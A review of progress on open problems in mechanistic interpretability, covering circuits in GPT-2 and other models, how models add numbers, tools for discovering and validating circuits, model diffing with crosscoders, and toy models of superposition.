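Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from factual prompts to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads of Pythia-1B over a million tokens, including some in the last layer, which have no later attention or MLP layer to compensate for them.

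The final normalisation step explains self-repair in the last layer. It divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model scales up everything that remains. For example, if the correct token's logit is 15 and the scaling rises by 2%, removing a contribution of 0.5 leaves 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they consider this figure a rough indication.

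Another part of the repair comes from "erasure" neurons, which normally cancel some of what earlier heads write and have less to cancel when a head is missing. A few neurons do much of this repair on any one token, but they differ from token to token. For the head that Rushing and Nanda examined in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens.

Item 2.20 is to find a general pattern for backup behaviour, and the evidence suggests there is no simple one. When a given head is removed, how much the rest of the model compensates varies widely between tokens, and it sometimes overcompensates, so that the model does better without the head. Rushing and Nanda speculate that each layer refines a running guess and that several heads can do the same job, with the earliest doing it and leaving a signal that it is done. In support, they found that the backup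 name movers copy names on some ordinary text, and also start copying names in IOI when they receive the input that the regular name movers normally see.

This account doesn't fit every head. Rushing and Nanda noticed that previous token and induction heads don't seem to get repaired, though they call this evidence anecdotal. Their observation is relevant to problem 2.19, on backups for the earlier heads in the IOI circuit. The work logged for that problem is a Google document.

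Ablation therefore tends to understate a head's normal contribution. Rushing and Nanda think this is tolerable when a researcher only needs to know which heads matter, because repair is usually incomplete and a few heads matter far more than the rest. This error is more serious for borderline heads.

### A head that suppresses repetition

Item 2.23 is about what the name movers, including the negative ones, do outside IOI. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) answered this for the negative name mover 10.7 in *Copy Suppression* by studying it on a large sample of web text.

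Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers of GPT-2 Small tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" the more likely completion. The head can therefore raise the probability of the right answer by lowering that of a wrong one, which answers the part of problem 2.23 about whether negative heads ever help. In IOI, the name movers predict "Mary", a name already in the text, and head 10.7 suppresses it as it would any other copied word.

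McDougall and colleagues first checked this in the weights. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, a token the head attends to is among the ten tokens it suppresses most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model is about to predict a token, the head attends most strongly to that same token elsewhere in the text. They then deleted everything the head does except this mechanism and compared the result with deleting the head's direct effect altogether. The mechanism preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

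That is much stronger support than an explanation of a few templates would have, though it covers a single head and leaves open exactly when the suppression switches on and how strongly. The suppression also explains some self-repair. When McDougall and colleagues removed the IOI name movers, the negative heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Most of the rest came from backup heads, which attend less to a name when the name movers are already copying it and more when they aren't.

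### Days, numbers and acronyms

Item 2.2 is about how a model continues "Monday, Tuesday" or "1 2 3 4". A single kind of attention head, which increments whatever it attends to, explains much of this behavior. In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters. If a successor head attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday". The same head turns "January" into "February" and "first" into "second".

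To do this, the head relies on a shared code for position in a sequence. Gould and colleagues split the representation of each word into one part for its sequence and another for its place in that sequence. When they combined the place part of a Roman numeral with the "month" part, they usually got the right month, although the numerals hadn't been in the data used to find the split. This failed for I, V and X, which are also letters. They also found ten features for the last digit within the code, so "2", "32" and "February" share a feature. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head produce "eighth".

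These edits succeeded in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months when the new digit was larger than the old one. They worked much worse when it was smaller, because the head is biased towards larger numbers in a way that the ten features don't capture. They also failed on days and letters.

Gould and colleagues also examined Pythia-1.4B's strongest successor head on ordinary text. Continuing sequences accounted for about 38% of the head's benefit to the model's predictions. The head also predicted acronyms, favoured larger numbers and occasionally copied words. A separate experiment showed that successor heads are necessary for numbering items in a list, the subject of problem 2.3. Both problems remain partly solved, because the paper explains how the head adds one but not fully how the model detects that a sequence needs continuing.

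The second job overlaps with item 2.4, on completing acronyms such as "RFU" for "Ringmaster Friendship Union". In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024), García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo used activation patching to find eight heads in GPT-2 Small involved in this task, and ablation to test them. Some of these heads attend to the capital letter the model needs next and copy it, using positional information to choose the word. The item as posed therefore counts as solved, though only for a particular prompt format.

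### Where a fact comes from

For problem 2.7, factual recall, the tracker links *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023), which studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by blocking attention between chosen positions, layer by layer. Given "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP layers gather many attributes of the company at the last token of its name. Information about the relation, "is owned by", reaches the final position. Later attention heads then extract the matching attribute, "Apple".

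Nanda had wanted to identify specific heads, or ideally neurons. In *Fact Finding* (2023), a year after his list, he and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain at the level of neurons how Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Early layers combine the tokens of the name, and by about the sixth MLP layer a linear probe can read the sport from the name's last token. The team couldn't explain how the neurons in between turn names into sports. The computation is spread over many neurons, and several simple hypotheses about it failed.

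They suggest this is because looking up unrelated facts has no intermediate steps for a researcher to understand. A network can sort numbers by using a rule, but nothing in an athlete's name determines their sport. If they are right, the best available explanation may be a description of the lookup's inputs and outputs, and the neuron-level version of problem 2.7 may have no satisfying answer.

Problem 2.10 is about memorised passages. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr et al., 2024) found that a small GPT-Neo model's recall of whole paragraphs depends heavily on its lower layers and on one early attention head that focuses on rare words. This locates part of the process but doesn't explain how the model stores the text.

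### Four accounts of addition

For problem 2.37, Nanda suggested looking for waves in the sum, as in modular addition, with periods that suit decimal numbers. Four groups have since reported how pretrained models add, and the sum 36 + 59 = 95 is enough to compare their accounts.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on addition and found waves of many periods in its activations. Slow waves give the approximate size of the answer, for example that it is near 95. Fast waves give its remainder when divided by small numbers, for example that it is odd. The MLP layers mostly compute the approximate size, and the attention layers mostly compute the remainders.

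*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) makes a stronger claim about three pretrained models, including GPT-J, none of which had extra training on addition. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100. They add by rotation, much like the clock algorithm. On the circle of period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. The angles add to 540 degrees, or 180 after a full turn, which is the position of 5, the last digit of 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with points from a fitted helix, which largely preserved the models' answers.

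In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual neurons in several models, including GPT-J. They found a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder. Each neuron raises the logits of the answers that fit its pattern, and the model gives the answer with the most combined support. They call this a bag of heuristics and argue that the models have neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised table.

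Anthropic researchers (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Their attribution graphs show how features found by a sparse dictionary method influence each other on one prompt. One path estimates the rough size of the answer. Another works out that the last digit is 5, using a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The two paths then combine. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one.

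These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. All four involve an approximate size and an exact remainder. A neuron that fires whenever the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic in one description and part of a wave with period 10 in another, and both can be correct. The accounts disagree about how the model gets from two numbers to the remainder of their sum. Rotation would be a single operation that works for any pair, whereas Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 looks more like an entry in an addition table. The clock and pizza networks showed that a good fit to a formula isn't enough to identify the method. A helix that survives patching shows what the model represents, but the model could compute it in more than one way. The models also differ in size and training, so they may not all use the same method.

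This problem is partly solved. Researchers still have to show from the weights how the MLP layers of one pretrained model combine two numbers, and to predict which sums the model will get wrong.

### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

Given the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a capable model answers "slow" without being told to give opposites. Item 2.36 asks how this few-shot learning works. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found part of the mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They used activation patching to find a few attention heads that carry information about the task, averaged each head's output over many prompts for that task, and added the averages. When they inserted the resulting vector into a model processing "fast" without any examples, the model often gave the opposite. The vector represents the task itself and works in contexts quite unlike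 the prompts it came from.

Until then, induction heads had been the main candidate explanation for in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt compared them with the heads behind function vectors in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), ablating each kind in twelve language models. Removing the function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads had comparatively little effect once Yin and Steinhardt excluded heads that belonged to both groups. However, many function vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so the two kinds are related.

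This identifies where the model represents the task after reading the examples. It explains much less about how the model infers from three pairs that the task is to give opposites, or how it handles tasks that no single vector can trigger.

### The remaining items

Several of the other puzzles have partial answers, often from papers on other topics. Item 2.30 is about why removing the first MLP layer ruins GPT-2 Small's performance. Nanda guessed that later layers use this layer's output as the real representation of each token. McDougall et al. and Gould et al. both adopted this as a working assumption and used it to make accurate predictions about attention heads. The erasure neurons are evidence for the memory clean-up proposed in item 2.32. Item 2.29 is about why models have so many induction heads. Singh et al. (2024) found that small transformers trained on artificial data form several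 induction heads whose effects add up.

For 2.34 and 2.35, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) described "concept induction heads" in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*. These heads copy a word's meaning instead of its exact tokens, and the model relies on them to translate words. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bears on 2.38. It found that a few enormous activations stay nearly constant whatever the input and act as fixed biases, so at least some of the residual stream's large coordinates don't correspond to a property of the text.

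Two of the coding problems have answers in models built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. They isolated small circuits for tracking nested brackets (2.14) and for choosing the right operation for a set or a string (2.16). Ordinary code models may do these tasks differently.

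The 14 items with no known work include some that sound easy:

- turning a name into an email address (2.5), or building one from written instructions (2.6)
- capitalising the word after a full stop (2.8)
- counting objects mentioned in a text (2.9)
- closing HTML tags (2.15)
- explaining how duplicate token heads avoid matching a token with itself (2.21)
- explaining IOI in GPT-Neo, which seems to rely more on MLP layers (2.22)
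- explaining from its weights how head 4.11 in GPT-2 Small attends so precisely to the previous token (2.26).

Volunteers signed up for problem 2.8 in April 2024 and problem 2.21 in January 2025, but the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* lists no results for either. Problem 2.11, reverse-engineering an induction head in a non-toy model, is a more surprising gap because induction heads appear in nearly every account of language models. McDougall and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had explained them in comparable detail only in toy models.

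## Were the requested tools for finding and checking circuits built?

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by hand, through a long series of patching experiments. Category 6 of the 2022 list is largely about making such work faster and learning when its methods give misleading results. In *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, Nanda wrote that the field had no established toolkit or standard of evidence, and that each paper seemed to use somewhat different techniques. The table covers the main items on finding circuits, checking them and comparing models.

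| Items | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | Find where direct logit attribution misleads | Solved |
| 6.3 | Repair it in GPT-Neo Small | Partly solved |
| 6.4 | Find where linearising the normalisation step misleads | Partly solved |
| 6.5, 6.7, 6.8 | Find where activation patching and ablation mislead | Solved |
| 6.6 | Find where causal scrubbing misleads | Solved |
| 6.10 | Find where a weight-based test for copying heads misleads | No known work |
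| 6.13, 6.47 | Automate path patching and the search for circuits | Solved |
| 6.14, 6.15 | Compare two ways of patching, and patch single layers | Solved |
| 6.18–6.20 | Detect previous token, duplicate token and induction heads | Solved |
| 6.22 | Detect few-shot learning heads | Partly solved |
| 6.46 | Measure whether a proposed circuit is the true one | Partly solved |
| 6.49, 6.54, 6.56, 6.58 | Compare two models and their internals | Partly solved |

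### Cutting a model down edge by edge

Item 6.47 is to build on Arthur Conmy's ongoing attempt to automate path patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presented the result about four months after Nanda's first post. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and each edge carries one component's output to a later component. GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.

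The researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, matching prompts that don't, and a threshold. The algorithm then works as follows.

1. Keep every edge at first, and save the activations from the second set of prompts.
2. Start at the output and move back towards the input. At each component, take the incoming edges one at a time and replace what the edge carries with the saved value.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.
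4. If the replacement raised the divergence by less than the threshold, leave the edge cut. Otherwise, restore it.

Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and earlier cuts have raised the divergence to 0.10. If cutting the next edge raises it to 0.12, the increase is only 0.02, so the edge stays cut. If cutting the one after that would raise it to 0.30, that edge is kept. The threshold applies to each cut separately, so many small increases can add up.

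ACDC can miss redundant components. If either of two heads can do a job alone, ACDC removes the one it tests first, because the other still works, and then keeps the second. The resulting circuit can perform the task but is incomplete. The order of testing can therefore change the result, as Conmy and colleagues saw in one of their tasks.

They checked the algorithm against circuits that people had found by hand. On the task of choosing a later year than one already mentioned, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit found by hand and together covered all five of its component types. They then varied the threshold and scored how well the method separated the known circuit's edges from the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is about what guessing would give. ACDC scored 0.87 on IOI, 0.85 on the year task and 0.98 on Python docstrings. When they replaced the KL divergence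 with each task's own measure, such as the logit difference, the scores fell to 0.59, 0.46 and 0.97.

ACDC also tended to miss the negative name movers. Removing a head that lowers the right answer's logit makes the model look better at the task, so a search for good performance discards it. Even when ACDC used KL divergence as its metric, it kept these heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, because people probably included some unnecessary edges and missed some important ones.

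Nanda wanted an automatic search, and ACDC is one, so items 6.13 and 6.47 count as solved. Item 6.46 separately covers how far to trust the circuits ACDC finds.

### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for each edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced those runs with an estimate, using an approximation that Nanda had proposed earlier that year. The estimate for each edge is the difference between its two activations multiplied by the slope of the task measure at the original activation. One backward pass, the computation that supplies slopes during training, gives the slopes for all the edges, so the whole calculation takes that pass and two ordinary runs, however many edges there are.

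The method, edge attribution patching, matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its estimates of patching effects are poor. On the docstring task, the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as they should have been. The slope at the starting point overstates the effect when the curve flattens out further along. Poor estimates can still be good enough because choosing the most important edges requires only a rough ranking. Syed and colleagues suggest using the method to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest.

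Later versions average the slope over several points between the two activations, a technique called integrated gradients. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these methods on four models. For each method they built circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, and measured each one's faithfulness:

(*d* of the circuit − *d* with everything ablated) ÷ (*d* of the full model − *d* with everything ablated),

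where *d* is the logit difference. A value of 1 means that the circuit prefers the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The scores below are roughly the average distance from 1 across circuit sizes, so lower is better.

| Method | GPT-2 Small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Llama-3.1, IOI | Llama-3.1, multiple choice | Llama-3.1, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
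| Patching each edge exactly | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| With integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Stable edges only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |

The last row is an entry in a competition on the same benchmark, described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). It discards edges whose estimated effect is positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. It did well on IOI and badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama, so no method is best everywhere. On Qwen, exact patching scores far below the fast methods that approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is partly because they had to run it on fewer examples, and partly because testing edges one at a time doesn't predict what happens when many are missing.

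These scores show that a circuit reproduces the model's output, but not that it is the mechanism the model uses. To test whether methods find the true mechanism, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had chosen in advance. The best method scored 0.81 at picking out the true edges, random edges scored 0.44, and exact patching scored 0.28.

Redundant heads remain an obstacle. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JunTaLearner, a method that accounts for interactions between components. Over twelve combinations of model and task, the average distance from full faithfulness was about 0.24 for its circuits and 0.92 for those of a rival method, MAttr. MAttr's circuits often favoured the right answer more strongly than the full model does, which adds to this distance. Both methods select whole heads and MLP layers, so their scores aren't comparable with those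 in the table.

### When patching and ablation mislead

Activation patching can mislead because changing one head does little when others compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small do. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes another problem, which arises when researchers patch a single direction in an activation instead of the whole activation.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 when the repeated name is John and −1 when it is Mary, but no later component reads it. The second is always 0, although later components would respond if it changed. Copying the whole activation from a Mary prompt into a John prompt changes (1, 0) to (−1, 0), which correctly has no effect. Patching only the diagonal direction, along which both numbers rise together, moves the John prompt to the Mary prompt's position on that diagonal.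 This subtracts 1 from both numbers, giving (0, −1). Later components respond to the −1, so the diagonal appears to be where the model stores the name, but the patch has activated a pathway that the model never uses for this purpose.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in practice, including in an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because some sensible explanations also meet it. Both sides could agree on the easy precaution of patching the whole activation as well and being suspicious if only the single direction has an effect.

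The choice of replacement value matters in ablation too. Item 6.8 is to find cases where one type of ablation fails and the others don't, and Conmy and colleagues found a clear one. They ran ACDC on small transformers compiled from known programs, so the true circuits were known. On a network that reverses lists, ACDC scored 0.20 when it replaced activations with those from other inputs, but it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold when it replaced them with zeros. This is probably because some components, such as those that work only with positions, produce the same output on every list of the same length. Replacing their output with that from another such list changes nothing, so they look unimportant.

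In language models, the usual problem is that a component may never output zero, so setting its output to zero can damage the model for reasons unrelated to the task, as with the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Replacing the output with one from a similar prompt avoids this, but the result then depends on which prompt is used. For example, patching from an IOI prompt with a different repeated name identifies the heads that track the repetition, while patching from one where only the place differs identifies nothing of interest.

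Item 6.14 is to compare patching between similar prompts with causal tracing, which adds random noise to the input and restores one activation at a time. Zhang and Nanda made this comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023). They found that the two methods sometimes identify different components, and they recommend using similar prompts because noise can push the model into states it never normally reaches. They also found that patching several adjacent layers together, the practice behind item 6.15, makes an effect look more concentrated than patching single layers does.

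### Reading predictions from the middle of a model

Direct logit attribution converts a component's output into logits, ignoring any processing by later components. The logit lens, which the anonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does the same with the whole residual stream after each layer. In GPT-2 it often shows the right answer emerging gradually, but it works badly in GPT-Neo Small. Items 6.2 and 6.3 are about finding where such readings fail and fixing them.

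*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) directly answers item 6.2. It describes a four-layer model in which later heads consistently erase what an earlier head wrote. Direct logit attribution assigns the earlier head a large effect on the answer, although much of its output never reaches the end of the model. The rescaling in the final normalisation step is another source of error, and Rushing and Nanda's measurements of it partly answer item 6.4.

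Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) fixed the logit lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer, they trained a linear map, plus a constant, to convert the residual stream into the form that the final layer uses, with the model's own final predictions as the target. The tuned lens gave sensible readings in models where the logit lens had failed, including GPT-Neo.

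However, because the map is trained to predict the final output, it may find information that the model has not yet used, and it could even complete a step that the model performs later. The tuned lens is therefore good for finding out what can be predicted from a layer's activations, but less good for attributing part of the answer to a particular head, which is what 6.3 was about.

### Testing whether a circuit is real

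In 2022, Nanda's favourite candidate for a general test was causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research had just published. While ACDC finds which edges matter, causal scrubbing tests a claim about what each component computes, by replacing activations that the claim treats as interchangeable. If the claim is that a head's output depends only on which name is repeated, the researcher can replace that output with the head's output on any other prompt in which John is the repeated name, even if the second name, the place and the object are all different. The researcher also replaces the activations that feed into the head, according to what the claim implies about each of them. If the model performs as well as before, the claim passes the test.

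Causal scrubbing is a demanding test. When Redwood's researchers used it to check the simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model, the account explained well under half of the heads' benefit, and they had to add several refinements to explain most of it. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) uses artificial networks with known workings to show that the test can also pass false claims. The replacements sometimes make the model better on some inputs and worse on others, and these effects offset each other in the average. The paper's examples answer item 6.6.

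Most researchers have used simpler faithfulness scores, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recalculated such scores for published circuits in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. The scores changed greatly with choices such as whether to ablate components or the edges between them, and whether to replace activations with an average or with values from another prompt. Papers often barely mention these choices, though a faithfulness score means little without them.

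In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) designed statistical tests of whether a circuit performs as well as the model, whether the model fails without it, and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Of the six circuits they examined, the ones that people had built into a network did well. Circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, including the IOI circuit, met the criteria to varying degrees.

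Recent work suggests that the problem extends to choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports running each discovery method 30 times per task and comparing equal-sized circuits from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes performed worse on new prompts, so a researcher who kept the most faithful candidate could discard a better one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores each circuit in six ways instead of one. These include stability, meaning whether the same method finds a similar circuit from a different sample of prompts.

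Item 6.46 is to find quantitative ways to show that a circuit is the true one. Researchers now have many ways to show that a circuit is wrong or incomplete, though there are good reasons not to rely on any one of them. The item is partly solved because they still have no score that establishes a circuit is correct when the model's mechanism is unknown.

### Comparing two models

Items 6.49 to 6.58 are about software that shows how two models differ. Some of the requested tools treat the models as black boxes, for example by finding the text on which their predictions differ most. Others compare weights and activations. Nanda suggested testing any such tool on attention-only models with one and two layers. Induction heads are the main thing the second layer adds, so a good tool should find them without help.

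The most developed method is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has a single strength on a given token but a separate direction in each model. If a feature's direction has nearly zero length in one model, the feature appears to exist only in the other. For example, comparing a model before and after chatbot training gives a list of shared features and a short list of apparently new ones.

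Some features on that second list turned out to be artefacts of the training objective, which penalizes both reconstruction error and the total strength of the features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the original, and the penalty is 0.4 per unit of strength. Leaving out the original model's part adds a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, while recording it in full adds a penalty of 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Training therefore sets that part to zero, and the feature looks new even though the original model had a weaker version.

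Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified this problem in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, and a related one in which the crosscoder splits a shared concept into separate features for the two models. In Gemma 2 2B, many features that seemed specific to the chat model were not. They corrected this by replacing the sparsity penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active features. The remaining chat-specific features were more plausible, and several related to refusing requests or detecting false information in the prompt.

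Simpler comparisons also work in some cases. Minder and colleagues ran a model and a copy fine-tuned on a narrow topic on the same unrelated text, then averaged the difference in their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), they report that this average was often enough to reveal the topic. Their method is close to what Nanda proposed in 6.56. For 6.58, Prakash, Shaham and colleagues patched activations from a fine-tuned model into the original. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), they report that fine-tuning had improved an existing circuit for tracking objects rather than replacing it.

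None of these is yet the tool that Nanda described. A crosscoder lists features that differ, but nobody can say how much of the difference in behaviour those features explain, or which changes the list misses. It also has the other weaknesses of sparse dictionary methods, including features that are hard to interpret. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the one- and two-layer models in which a general tool finds induction heads unaided.

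### The tools nobody wrote a paper about

Items 6.18 to 6.20 are to detect previous token, duplicate token and induction heads automatically, with a suggestion to add the detectors to TransformerLens. All three tasks are now routine. A researcher can feed a model random tokens that repeat, such as A B C D A B C D, and look at where each head attends from the second B. A previous token head attends to the second A, a duplicate token head to the first B, and an induction head to the first C, the token that followed B last time. A head's score is its average attention on the expected token. TransformerLens includes a function that scores heads against all three patterns, which a newcomer can run in a few lines of code.

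Induction heads were already an easy case in 2022. Nanda had used the same code to chart them in 40 models, so 6.20 was mostly a request to package something that existed. *Tooling and Automation*, the tracker's page for category 6, lists 56 of the 59 items and omits these three. The page may hide rows with logged work, in which case the uncertain 29th problem in the Manifold count was more likely 6.20 than 6.2.

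A pattern score measures what a head does on random tokens, and the head may behave differently on ordinary text. Detecting more complicated roles requires causal evidence. For example, researchers find function vector heads by activation patching, which partly answers item 6.22. To find the S-inhibition and name mover heads of item 6.24, researchers still mostly repeat the original analysis on each new model.

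## Which questions about superposition in toy models were answered?

Tools for finding circuits usually treat an MLP layer as a single unit because many of its neurons are polysemantic. The likely cause is superposition, and *Toy Models of Superposition* ended with fourteen open questions about it. Most of items 4.1 to 4.20 on the 2022 list involve varying that paper's toy networks.

### Two features in one dimension

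The paper's main network, the ReLU output model, compresses *n* features, *x*, into *m* numbers, *h*, and then tries to restore them:

*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, and the network uses these directions both to store the features and to read them back. The bias, *b*, adds a constant to each reading. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors (*x* − *x*′)², each weighted by an importance that Elhage and colleagues chose for that feature.

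The smallest interesting case has two equally important features and one hidden number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and the bias is 0. With *W* = (1, 0), the network stores only the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second. The loss is 1 whenever the second feature is present, so it averages *p*. With *W* = (1, −1), the hidden number is the first feature minus the second.

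| Features | *h* | Readings | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

Superposition gives an average loss of 2*p*², which is less than the loss of *p* from dropping a feature when *p* is below 1/2. At *p* = 0.01, the loss is 0.0002 with superposition and 0.01 with a dropped feature. The ReLU is essential, because without it the network would output −1 for an absent feature whenever the other one appeared.

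If the second feature has importance *I*, dropping the less important feature gives a loss of *p* times the smaller of 1 and *I*, and superposition gives a loss of *p*²(1 + *I*). The two losses are equal at *p* = 1/2 when the features are equally important, and at about *p* = 0.09 when one is ten times as important as the other. The losses change smoothly, but the best weights jump from one arrangement to another at this point, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They trained small networks across a grid of importances and sparsities and found sharp boundaries between ignoring the extra feature, sharing a dimension, and giving it the whole dimension.

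In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, without a bias, and found that a third arrangement, *W* = (0.71, 0.71), is sometimes best. In the 0-or-1 version, this network outputs one half for both features when either is present alone, and the correct values when they occur together. Its loss is *p*(1 − *p*), which is lower than superposition's when *p* is above 1/3. If the network can also adjust its bias and the size of its weights, superposition is again the best of the three for every *p* below 1/2.

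### Triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured how much of a dimension each feature gets by dividing the squared length of its direction by the sum of its squared overlaps with all the directions, including its own. A feature with a dimension to itself gets 1. Two features with opposite directions each get 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three features in a triangle, with directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, each get 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3.

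As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per feature clustered at a few values: 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which fit eight features into three dimensions). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible.

Triangles work well because one feature at strength 1 gives readings of 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to 0. But if all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and *h* is 0, so no decoder could distinguish this input from one with no features.

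Elhage and colleagues suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their set-up, and later work gives that some support. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained similar networks on features that were present only one time in a thousand. They found no clean shapes, only an upper limit on how much two directions overlapped.

### The fourteen questions

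Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, assessed fifty open questions from the 2022 paper and from Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review. They counted only two as answered, one of which concerns sparse dictionary methods. The table uses this report's labels, where "unresolved" means that people have worked on a question without reaching an answer.

| Question from the 2022 paper | Outcome |
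|---|---|
| Is there a statistical test for superposition? | Superseded |
| Can we control whether it occurs? | Partly solved |
| Does any model of it have a closed-form solution? | Solved |
| How realistic are the toy models? | Unresolved |
| Can we estimate how important and how sparse real features are? | Partly solved |
| Does superposition go away with scale? | Unresolved |
| What is the most principled definition? | Partly solved |
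| How much do we understand if only some neurons are interpretable? | Superseded |
| How many features should we expect? | Partly solved |
| Is the phase change related to those in compressed sensing? | Unresolved |
| How does superposition relate to non-robust features? | Partly solved |
| What can networks compute on features in superposition? | Partly solved |
| What changes if features are not independent? | Partly solved |
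| Can models use non-linear representations? | Partly solved |

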